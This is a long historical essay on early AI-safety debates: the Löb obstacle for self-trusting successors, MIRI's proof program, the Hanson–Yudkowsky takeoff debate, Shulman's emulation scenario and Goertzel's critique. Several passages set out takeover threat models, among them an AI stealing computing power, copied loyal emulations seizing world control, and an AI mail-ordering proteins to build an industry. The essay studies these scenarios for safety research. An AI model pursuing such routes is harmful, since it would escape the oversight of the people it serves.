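An AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Suppose *T*₁₀ includes the assumption that everything *T*₉ proves is true, *T*₉ includes the same assumption about *T*₈, and so on down to *T*₀. An AI that starts with *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, but after ten generations no weaker system is left in the series. An AI meant to keep getting more intelligent for as long as it can would have to accept a weaker standard of proof with each successor.

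In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) proposed other ways around the problem, including letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. Yudkowsky had rejected that kind of restriction in his chapter, writing that any solution that depends on the AI being unable to modify itself must be broken. Keeping those parts fixed might still be reasonable in exchange for a proof, provided that the AI has no incentive to get around the restriction.

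### What became of the proof program

MIRI's researchers made progress on the logic during the 2010s. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies even to computers, which can search only for proofs of limited length. The same year, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A system that uses it can come to trust its own future estimates, but the method takes far too much computing power to be practical.

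Critch's bounded theorem also has a constructive use. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies it to a program that can read another program's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The paper shows that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if they can search long enough, rather than wait for each other forever.

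None of this produced a design for a Friendly AI. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its governance researchers have since proposed a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

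Work on the Löb obstacle has continued on a smaller scale. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself, and offers two that don't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility will preserve its own properties. But such an agent gives up the certainty that made proof attractive, so many small risks can again add up.

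### What machines could prove in 2026

Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that no theorem-proving program could verify a whole chip without human guidance. AI can now do much of the work he assigned to the human. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI, worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude produced 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate results.

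AI can now also prove facts about software on a large scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

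EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where testing programs feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs assume a particular mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and they don't show that a library gives the right answers.

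Such advances have encouraged others to revive the demand for proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled AGI is to build machines that provably meet human requirements. They expect AI to help by proving facts about software and working out what happens inside other AIs.

To prove that an AI's goals are good, however, someone must first define "good" mathematically. Programmers can do this for "never crashes", but nobody has done it for humanity's extrapolated volition. An archived 2013 version of the Wikipedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* lists, as part of MIRI's research agenda, making that idea precise enough for a program specification. If the definition were flawed, the AI would pursue the wrong goal even if a machine had checked the proof perfectly.

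Any proof about what an AI will do in the world also needs assumptions about the world. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these assumptions include arbitrary starting probabilities, so the conclusions are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a fair criticism of guarantees about outcomes, but it has less force against the narrower guarantee Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted in 2010, which concerned only what the AI would try to do. Even that guarantee requires finding the AI's goals in its workings. A proof that the software running an AI will never crash doesn't show what those goals are, since a hostile AI could run on it as reliably as a friendly one.

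## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on takeoff, 2008

Yudkowsky wanted proof in advance mainly because he expected takeoff to be sudden. Robin Hanson had doubted that it would be since 1998, when he collected comments on the Singularity, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length on *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. Their debate was the closest examination of the takeoff assumption in that decade. It included guest posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman, who later wrote about catastrophic risk with Yudkowsky.

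Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improved versions to itself, and continues until it can undercut most of the world's industries at once. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why it should sound more reasonable if an AI replaced the company.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

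Yudkowsky noticed that most of his critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". In a local takeoff, one AI or one project gets so far ahead that nobody else can restrain it. In a global takeoff, the whole economy speeds up together and the leaders don't get far ahead of their rivals. Either kind can be fast, but in a local takeoff the outcome depends on one machine's goals, while in a global one, competitors, customers and courts still have some power over it.

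### Why progress should fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky treated natural selection and human thought as two ways of searching for rare, good designs. How fast a search progresses depends on how good the nearby untried designs are, how much computing power or how many trials are available, and how well the search uses them. He argued that for almost all of history, the search process stayed much the same while its products improved. For example, natural selection did not become better at finding designs because it had produced cats, and scientists still have brains of the same design as the first farmers.

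Yudkowsky argued that progress could still jump in several ways. In a cascade, one advance makes the next possible, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debts, and records to writing. In a cycle, a process feeds on its own output, like the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. An insight, such as calculus, makes a whole class of problems easy to solve. He also expected a superior mind to find shortcuts that nobody could foresee, which he called "magic". That possibility is a reason for humility, but it is hard to test.

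Yudkowsky put the most weight on recursion. For example, if an AI is asked to find a better way to store and retrieve memories and succeeds, it can adopt that method itself and become better at its next task, including finding further improvements.

Recursion alone does not guarantee a takeoff. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it makes itself 20 percent faster, it might use the time saved to find further speedups and reach 24 percent, then 24.8, but it would never get past 25. EURISKO, which could modify its own rules for making rules, had also stopped improving. As in 1998, Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would either stall like these programs or take off, and that a smooth rise would require "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

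He explained the mathematics with a bond. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a friend buys one for $10,000 and spends the $500 it pays each year. After fifty years he has had $25,000 to spend and still owns $10,000. If he had reinvested the money at the same 5 percent, he would have about $115,000. Spending the interest gives a total that grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. Reinvesting it makes the rate of growth depend on the total so far:

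d*y*/d*t* = *my*.

Yudkowsky used the equation to show why trends that formed without this feedback need not continue once it begins. He did not think anyone could solve such an equation for a real AI.

### What an exponent can and cannot settle

A slightly more general equation shows what the two men needed to know. It is only an illustration, not a model of any actual system. Let *I* be an AI's capability, starting at 1, and suppose that

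d*I*/d*t* = *I*ᵏ.

When *k* is 1, the solution is exponential growth, *I* = *e*ᵗ. For any other *k*, it is

*I* = (1 + (1 − *k*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *k*)).

If *k* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If *k* is above 1, *I* becomes infinite at time 1/(*k* − 1). This *k* is an exponent, unlike a reactor's multiplication factor.

| *k* | Time to double | Time to grow 100-fold | Time to grow 10,000-fold | Time to become infinite |
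|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 18 | 198 | never |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 9.2 | never |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |

The equation stops applying before it reaches infinity, because a real machine would run into physical limits first. Yudkowsky gave the same caveat about his own equations.

The table shows that fizzling and exploding are not the only possible outcomes. With *k* at 0.5, the AI never stalls, and its capability eventually passes any given level. A stall like the compiler's requires the further assumption that the improvements run out. Values slightly above and below 1 are also hard to tell apart for a long time. If the unit of time is a year, the AI takes 4.6 years to grow a hundredfold when *k* is 1 and 3.7 years when it is 1.1. Both are soft takeoffs, but both would be hard takeoffs if the unit were a week.

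Finding *k* would require measuring how the yield of research changes as the AI improves. Here *I* is the amount of research the AI does in a month. If a given amount of research always adds the same amount to *I*, then *k* is 1. If the yield halves each time *I* doubles, *k* is 0 and progress is linear. If the yield doubles each time *I* doubles, *k* is 2. Nobody had such measurements in 2008. A commenter replying to Yudkowsky on *Sustained Strong Recursion* called it "an open question what sorts of AIs would do that", and Yudkowsky himself wrote that most AIs would not take off.

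Recursive self-improvement may also begin gradually, with AI taking over more of the research over time. Yudkowsky was impatient with people who said that humanity was already improving itself recursively, because inventing science does not rewire anyone's brain. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work. The share of work that people do matters because they can slow the process. If they do a tenth of the research at their usual pace and an AI does the rest instantly, research goes only ten times as fast.

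Yudkowsky used evolution as evidence about yields. Natural selection had acted on brains with roughly constant force, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that returns on better brain design had not diminished up to the human level, even for a blind search. This is weak evidence about returns above that level, where an AI would be searching. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not.

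Yudkowsky also thought a slow AI might suddenly acquire more hardware. He imagined one running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. If it took over poorly secured computers on the Internet, or rented them, it might have ten thousand times the computing power and work ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. The time would fall to weeks only if each improvement sped up the search for the next.

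By 2008 Yudkowsky had stopped using hardware to forecast dates, and he wrote that he now felt betrayed by such forecasts. But he still suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the day, or perhaps one from 1996. He called this a "very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it.

### Growth as a series of modes

Hanson relied on the study of economic growth, whose concepts thousands of researchers had tested on many cases. He saw history as long periods of steady growth, separated by rare and abrupt changes to a faster rate. Such periods began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15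 years under industry.

Another jump on that scale would cut the economy's doubling time from years to weeks. Hanson estimated that the change would take a few years at most and that the economy would then double every week to every month. Even at one doubling a month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Hanson therefore also expected very fast growth, and by ordinary standards his forecast is almost as strange as Yudkowsky's.

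The pattern rests on very few cases, and Hanson put the chance that it would not continue at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky's main objection was that every period of human growth had depended on neurons running at the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he wrote, he would be "downright indignant" to see slower progress than before. He also asked why the next doubling time should be about a month both for a self-improving AI and for a set of drugs that each added five IQ points, when he would have guessed seven years for the drugs. Hanson answered that his figure was an average over everything that might come next, and that particular inventions could differ from it.

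Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the searcher matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should coincide with them. Of five major events in the early fossil record, perhaps two fitted. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help anyone grow food. Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to measure how fast useful information accumulates, which population and output measure poorly. For instance, a better wolf that burns more energy may leave the world with fewer wolves. The reply is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to disprove. Hanson told him that he needed other data if he could not connect the theory to the historical record.

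Hanson's doubts about a local takeoff came from asking why some inventions put their inventors so far ahead. Early life eliminated every competitor, and humans left the other apes behind. The first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over their neighbors, and Hanson thought this was because neighbors could copy them. Britain once dominated much of the world, but other countries soon had steam engines too. He listed over a dozen factors that affect how far a winner gets ahead, including shared standards, trade in parts, and whether success depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. He thought information had become much easier to copy over time, partly because of shared standards, and took this as a good sign for the future.

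### A mouse, an ape and an encyclopedia

The closest thing to a real UberTool was the laboratory of computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the lab lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without gaining a lead over anyone. Hanson thought more brilliance would not have saved it, because useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users.

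Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had helped with only a small part of the work, since most of it happens in the brain. If Engelbart expected a computer to make a writer 20 percent more productive by replacing the typewriter, but overestimated the labor spent fighting the typewriter by a factor of ten, the real gain would be 2 percent. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a percent.

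This explains Engelbart's failure well, and it applies equally to an AI project. As long as the AI does a small share of the research and the project takes most of its ideas from the rest of the field, the project cannot get far ahead either. Yudkowsky's scenario begins only when one system can do by itself most of the intellectual work that the outside world does. Hanson doubted that any system would get that far before its rivals had something similar.

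Both men also compared humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, but chimpanzees have no part in human technology. To Yudkowsky, this suggested that a few final changes can make a mind far more powerful, like a machine that works only once its last gear is in place. He called it a light suggestion, because evolution can make many changes in a few million years.

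Hanson explained the same gap by the barrier between species. Genes for a better brain could not pass from humans to chimpanzees, while ideas pass easily between humans. He asked what similar barrier would stop future inventions from spreading. Yudkowsky answered that a person cannot install a better cortical algorithm, even if AIs trade such improvements among themselves. That explains why people would fall behind AIs, but Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs. Programs can copy code more easily than people can copy skills, so Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff needed a further reason why one AI would stay ahead, such as secrecy or progress too fast for others to copy.

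Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's database of common-sense knowledge. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, so he wanted people to type in knowledge until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this plausible. If knowledge matters more than architecture, a clever new design gives its owner only a modest lead, because the system still has to acquire the knowledge.

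Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing its English words with random symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he expected Cyc to be left with only a little arithmetic and logic. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. Hanson objected that scrambling a person's words would also ruin their conversation, even though people use real knowledge to converse.

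The two positions were less opposed than they sounded. A program may need both a great deal of content and an architecture that can absorb it. If so, Lenat could be right that programs lacked content but wrong about supplying it by hand. That would still support Hanson's position less than he hoped, because an AI that could absorb content by itself might acquire it quickly.

Hanson later extended his argument to cities. In a February 2010 post, he cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people there had organized themselves. He argued that nobody fears a genius will discover the theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to take over the world. In his view, cities work because people got thousands of details right, and he expected minds to improve the same way.

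### Shulman and the copied engineers

Hanson thought the first machine intelligence would probably be a whole-brain emulation, or upload. He expected this to take two to six decades, while most veteran AI researchers he knew of thought hand-coded AI was many decades away. In his scenario, dozens of groups start trying once a project with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. News of a success brings in huge investment, so the leader is at most about a year ahead. The leader cuts the cost of running an emulation until it is cheaper than a human worker, then starts selling. Customers and regulators need months or years to adjust. The owners make trillions of dollars but do not gain control of the world.

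Shulman argued that the leader would have something better to do with its emulations than sell them. It could copy its own best engineers and set them to work on making emulations cheaper. He wrote *s* for the research done so far, in researcher-years, *h* for the hardware available, and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research then accumulates at the rate

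d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, research doubles steadily on any amount of hardware, and more hardware only shortens the doubling time. Shulman was therefore wrong to believe that steady doubling would need a different, very specific function *e* for each amount of hardware, but he was right that the doubling time could be very short.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people needed 5,000 researcher-years to produce the first useful emulation, and that the project can then run a million copies at human speed. The copies do another 5,000 researcher-years of work in less than two days, doubling the total. If each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many copies, every later doubling also takes less than two days. If each doubling lets it run only 41 percent more, the doublings get slower, and the tenth takes about six weeks. If each doubling lets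 it run four times as many, the whole series takes less than four days. This assumes that a million copies achieve as much as a million separate researchers and never have to wait for an experiment.

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. He argued that emulations working in-house cost their owner whatever they could have earned elsewhere, so the project gets no discount by using its own. Miller added that a rival could borrow all the money it needed to catch up if investors expected it to make a profit. Shulman answered that nobody else could buy such emulations at any price until the leader sold its design. He also expected governments to seize the technology rather than let a firm sell it.

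Hanson's reasoning works once there is a market in emulations, but Shulman was concerned with the months before that. They therefore disagreed about whether the leader would delay sales. Hanson thought the revenue would be too tempting to put off. Shulman thought a firm would make far more by first improving its product in secret, and that a state would care more about power than revenue. Miller feared a race between the American and Chinese militaries, in which each would do better by taking chances with friendliness whatever the other did.

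Copying could also keep conspirators from falling out, a common obstacle to seizing power. A project could scan one loyal person, make millions of copies, test them and restore them from backups if their values drifted. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

Shulman then based an objection on Hanson's own scenario, in which emulations would earn barely enough to pay for their hardware and owners would evict millions of them whenever better-trained ones came along. Shulman argued that owners with enough control to make whole populations accept this could also use those populations to take over the world. Hanson answered that many poor societies had accepted early death without being totalitarian. He suggested offering obsolete emulations a cheap retirement at low speed, or replacing them gradually so that they could not easily organize a revolt. Shulman asked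 how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use such methods to take control of the world. Hanson gave no figure and compared the worry to fears that less privacy on the Internet would turn the United States into a dictatorship.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He asked how much more thinking ability a mind gains by investing what it already has in better algorithms, faster processors or more processors, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He set out three possible answers, using a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor as a metaphor.

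If the factor is below 1, growth in intelligence fizzles out. For example, if performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in, an AI that puts in a million units of work gets back 6, using base-10 logarithms. If it adds those 6 to the million and tries again, it gets 6.000003. In this world, engineers could build a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and it might be cheaper to employ people.

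With a factor slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work and the economy speeds up, but no single AI has much effect compared with billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The view allows for the economy to double every month to every year, which is fast but would give people some chance to react.

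The third case is an explosion. Fermi could control his reactor because some of the neutrons came late, and Yudkowsky compared those neutrons to improvements that have to wait for new chip factories. An AI that can rewrite its software, or rent or steal existing computers, does not have to wait. He expected such an AI to become intelligent enough to design molecular machinery before these quick gains ran out.

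Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as curves and state which past observations would rule them out. The relevant evidence included brain evolution, the progress of chess programs and the history of computer chips. This partly answered Hanson's 2008 complaint that accounts of takeoff were vague compared with economists' models. But it was a plan for a model, and Yudkowsky supplied no curve that could predict when an intelligence explosion would start or how long it would last, and he doubted that anyone could predict the date.

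### Where the argument stopped

Neither man had changed the other's mind by the end of 2008. In one of his closing posts, Hanson wrote that there was not much to the core of Yudkowsky's argument. He guessed that an AI would have to become more than 10²⁰ times as capable within about a week to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky had not given such a figure, and an AI might need a much smaller gain if it could exploit a few decisive weaknesses. Hanson had also questioned how a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order some proteins by mail could know enough to build an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky thought the proteins might be enough, because the protein-making machinery in living cells can already build many things, including copies of itself.

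Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson returned to it in a 2014 post.

Hanson's position produced more forecasts that could be checked. He expected emulation to come before hand-coded AI, but companies have instead built capable AI by training neural networks on human writing. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. He expected the leading emulation project to be no more than about a year ahead, and comparing when rival companies reach the same level can show whether this holds for other kinds of AI. His forecast that the economy would double within weeks will take longer to judge, since he thought the change would be substantially overdue only after a century.

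Yudkowsky deliberately avoided numbers because he believed his theory supported only loose conclusions. But he did claim that self-improvement would either stall or explode. If AI did a growing share of AI research over a long period and progress sped up only gradually, that would count against his claim. It would not refute it, because he never specified how capable an AI had to be before the explosion began.

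## Goertzel, Karnofsky and other outside critics, 2010–2012

By 2010 the Singularity Institute's ideas had spread beyond the mailing lists, and some of its new followers were blunter than its staff. When Ben Goertzel blogged about OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everyone. One wrote that anybody who went ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". In October 2010 Goertzel replied with an essay, published on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, in which he called their belief the "Scary Idea".

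Goertzel was a sympathetic critic. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, the institute had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and he was still one of its advisers. He agreed that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but he rejected the claim that building it without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably do so.

### The Scary Idea

Goertzel had never seen the argument for this claim written down in one place, so he pieced it together from conversations and the institute's writings, and found that it had four premises.

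| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Doubtful: human values have always changed and already take many forms, so they are probably robust |
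| Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and AI will reach that level gradually |
| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design | Unknown: the odds depend on features of the AI that researchers will discover by experiment |

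Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. But for disaster to be highly likely, each premise must be highly probable. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of ending badly. The risk is then 25 percent, which is too low to call "highly likely" but high enough to deserve an enormous research effort. Goertzel complained that the institute's supporters ignored this middle ground. They first said that disaster was almost certain and, when he pressed them, argued instead that it was "better safe than sorry".

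Goertzel also thought the premise about random minds was irrelevant, since nobody proposed to build one. He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. This answers the first premise well, but it makes the second more important, because the outcome now depends on how far such an AI's values can differ from human values while it remains safe to live with. His evidence that values are robust comes from people, who all have much the same kind of brain. Their values may have changed over the centuries without going very far, but a machine that works differently need not stay within the same range.

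### What "provably" could mean

Goertzel asked what the institute's supporters meant by "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so he suggested that a provably safe AI might be one whose safety follows from assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. That party could be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute itself.

Goertzel doubted that a proof of an AI's friendliness would be worth much. Computers are physical objects, so the proof would rely on physical laws, which physicists occasionally revise. Nor could it rule out an alien race waiting to eat everyone once humanity reaches an IQ of 333, an example he thought no more outlandish than the Scary Idea. People also know what they value mostly through experience and empathy, and he didn't see how anyone could define those values precisely enough to prove a theorem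 about them. He called coherent extrapolated volition a great science-fiction notion and "incredibly infeasible".

Goertzel's last doubt was about computing power. He had sketched a design, called GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, but it would need far more computing power than anyone could supply. He suspected that any system able to reach high intelligence on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

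Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the proof, which he had never expected to guarantee safety. He thought that an AI whose goals provably survive self-modification might turn out well, that one built without such a proof was certain to turn out badly, and that most of the difficulty was in choosing the right thing to prove. This answers the objections about physics and aliens, which apply only to a complete guarantee. It doesn't answer the objection about computing power, because the institute had no practical design to which a proof could apply. Goertzel also wanted him to justify the claim that an AI built without a proof was certain to turn out badly.

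Goertzel preferred to learn by experiment. Researchers would build artificial toddlers, robot maids, video game characters and helpers for scientists, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results. People could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies. The plan works only if the early systems stay weak long enough to study, so it depends on his rejection of the hard takeoff premise. He admitted that nasty people might misuse the early systems, and this worried him more than takeoff did. But he thought delay would also harm people, since advanced AI could cure diseases, and he joked that anyone who held back a helpful AI over speculative worries was "killing my grandma".

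### Replies from Hanson and the institute

Goertzel had listed Robin Hanson among the thinkers who knew the Scary Idea well and didn't accept it. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson partly agreed. He was still very skeptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement would take over the world within a month. Even if that were about to happen, he thought there was only a remote chance that the machine's makers could constrain it with a provably friendly design, and an even smaller chance that a small, secretive team would do so.

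Yet Hanson still expected machines to bring a sudden jump in growth. He also thought that competition would inevitably produce creatures with different values from ours, who would behave in ways we would dislike. In that sense, he considered it likely that unfriendly AI would arrive through a fast takeoff, but he saw little point in trying to prevent it soon. People's values differ from their ancestors', and he could accept the same of his descendants. He thought a world government strong enough to stop the change would be more dangerous than the change itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on much of the forecast and still disagree about whether it described a catastrophe.

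The institute's fullest answer came in early 2012 from Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) first discussed philosophy, then whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Their example was a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought such a machine would be unlikely to change its goal, because it would evaluate any change by its existing goal.

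Goertzel suspected that nobody could build it. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected real minds to run partly on processes that no stated goal controls. He also expected their goals to change as they dealt with the world, and to drift away from any as stupid as this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and pointed out that the institute had none for its side either.

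If Goertzel was right about drift, his own plan has a problem, because an AI raised to be kind might drift too. His plan depends on the drift leading towards goals that people would welcome. He had an intuition that it would, which he described as harmony "with the Cosmos", but Muehlhauser could not see what that meant.

Goertzel then asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was a shared intuition with no such argument behind it. He thought the holes in the argument might be the reason nobody had written it up. Muehlhauser promised to write clear arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them. He conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that no clear, formal argument for it had appeared, at least to his satisfaction. He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky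 had, ten years earlier, written something like David Chalmers's philosophical paper on the Singularity.

This was a large admission, twelve years after the institute's founding. Muehlhauser had already begun to fill the gap with a paper on the basic case for an intelligence explosion. Goertzel found it agreeable and a little dull, since it claimed only that an uncontrolled explosion *could* destroy everything people value. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) addressed the harder premise about values, drawing on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Their argument supports the claim that programmers will struggle to write those values down, but not Goertzel's version of the premise, in which an AI that starts with roughly human values soon loses them.

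### Early and gentle, or late and sudden

Goertzel expected AI to approach human level gradually. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg argued that whether to expect a gentle takeoff depended on what was limiting AI progress. He was summarizing a talk he had given the day before with Carl Shulman, who was then at the institute.

A common argument for expecting superintelligence this century held that cheap computers would match the brain by about 2040, that human-level AI would follow within thirty years, and that an intelligence explosion would come after that. Critics usually attacked the middle step, because having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing how to write the software. Sandberg thought the critics had a point, because computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable jump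 in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress in AI might depend on rare insights that have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve what 1,000 people achieve in ten.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the biggest project will build the first human-level AI as soon as it can afford a computer to run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so at first the AI can grow no faster than hardware does. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving for years after they are powerful enough to run such an AI. Whoever then finds the missing insight can use this surplus computing power, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies at once.

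Suppose that in year 0 the largest project can afford to run only one human-level AI, and that the computing power it can afford doubles every 18 months.

| Software ready in | Copies on the first day | Wait until a million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1 | 30 years |
| Year 15 | about 1,000 | 15 years |
| Year 30 | about 1,000,000 | none |

If the field employs 10,000 human researchers, the AI of year 0 enlarges the workforce by 0.01%, while the AI of year 30 makes it about a hundred times larger overnight.

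Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a Singularity that is both late and smooth. This was awkward for anyone who told the institute not to worry because AI was very difficult. The harder the software is, the longer the overhang builds and the less warning people get. He thought a late breakthrough would leave little time to make the AI docile and would tempt its owners to cut corners on safety. He considered several remedies, such as building institutions in advance, working harder on the software now, or developing brain emulation first, but was not confident in any of them. Few people would maintain expensive defenses against something that seemed unlikely, and he asked who would want to slow progress in computer chips.

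The argument's own premise weakens it. If extra researchers barely speed up the search for insights, a million extra copies of an AI may not speed it up much either. The late AI would still transform the economy, since most work does not depend on rare insights, but its intelligence might rise slowly. Its owners could partly avoid this by running one copy a thousand times faster instead of running a thousand copies. Ten years of thinking would then take less than four days, though physical experiments would take as long as before.

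An early AI may not bring a gentle takeoff either. If it is as inefficient as the seed AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 1998, learning to run efficiently could let the same hardware run a hundred copies instead of one, which in the example equals ten years of hardware progress. Sandberg's rule therefore holds only if the first AI uses its computers fairly efficiently.

The institute took up the overhang argument. In 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the world might go from one AI to ten billion as fast as people could copy the software, so machines could suddenly become dominant even without recursive self-improvement.

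### Szabo and the division of labor

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for his work on cryptography and digital contracts, thought the institute's whole picture of machine intelligence was wrong. He accepted that computers help improve computers, as they had since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, but he objected to the idea of one general mind that does everything.

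Modern economies are productive because people specialize, and Szabo saw the same pattern in machines. Engineers had automated arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each grew rapidly before leveling off. Machines now did quadrillions of additions for every one a person did in their head, and hardly anybody minded. He expected such automation to continue until specialized programs did nearly all the world's intellectual work. A general AI that arrived after that would be worse at every job than an existing specialized program. It couldn't compete with these programs in business or war, so it would add little to the dangers they already posed.

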